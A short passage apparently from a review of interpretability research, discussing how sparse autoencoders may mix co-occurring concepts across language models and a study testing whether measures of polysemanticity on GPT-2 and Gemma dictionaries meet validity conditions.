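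This affects how to interpret the interference that Gong and colleagues found. Two language models trained on similar text will contain many of the same co-occurring concepts, and their sparse autoencoders may mix those concepts in the same way even if the models represent them separately. Checking the results with a method that doesn't rely on sparse autoencoders would help rule this out.

It is also hard to measure how mixed a dictionary is when the true concepts are unknown. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity should satisfy, and checked existing measures on sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma. No widely used measure clearly satisfied the conditions, and one based on feature descriptions written by a language model did worse than far simpler ones.
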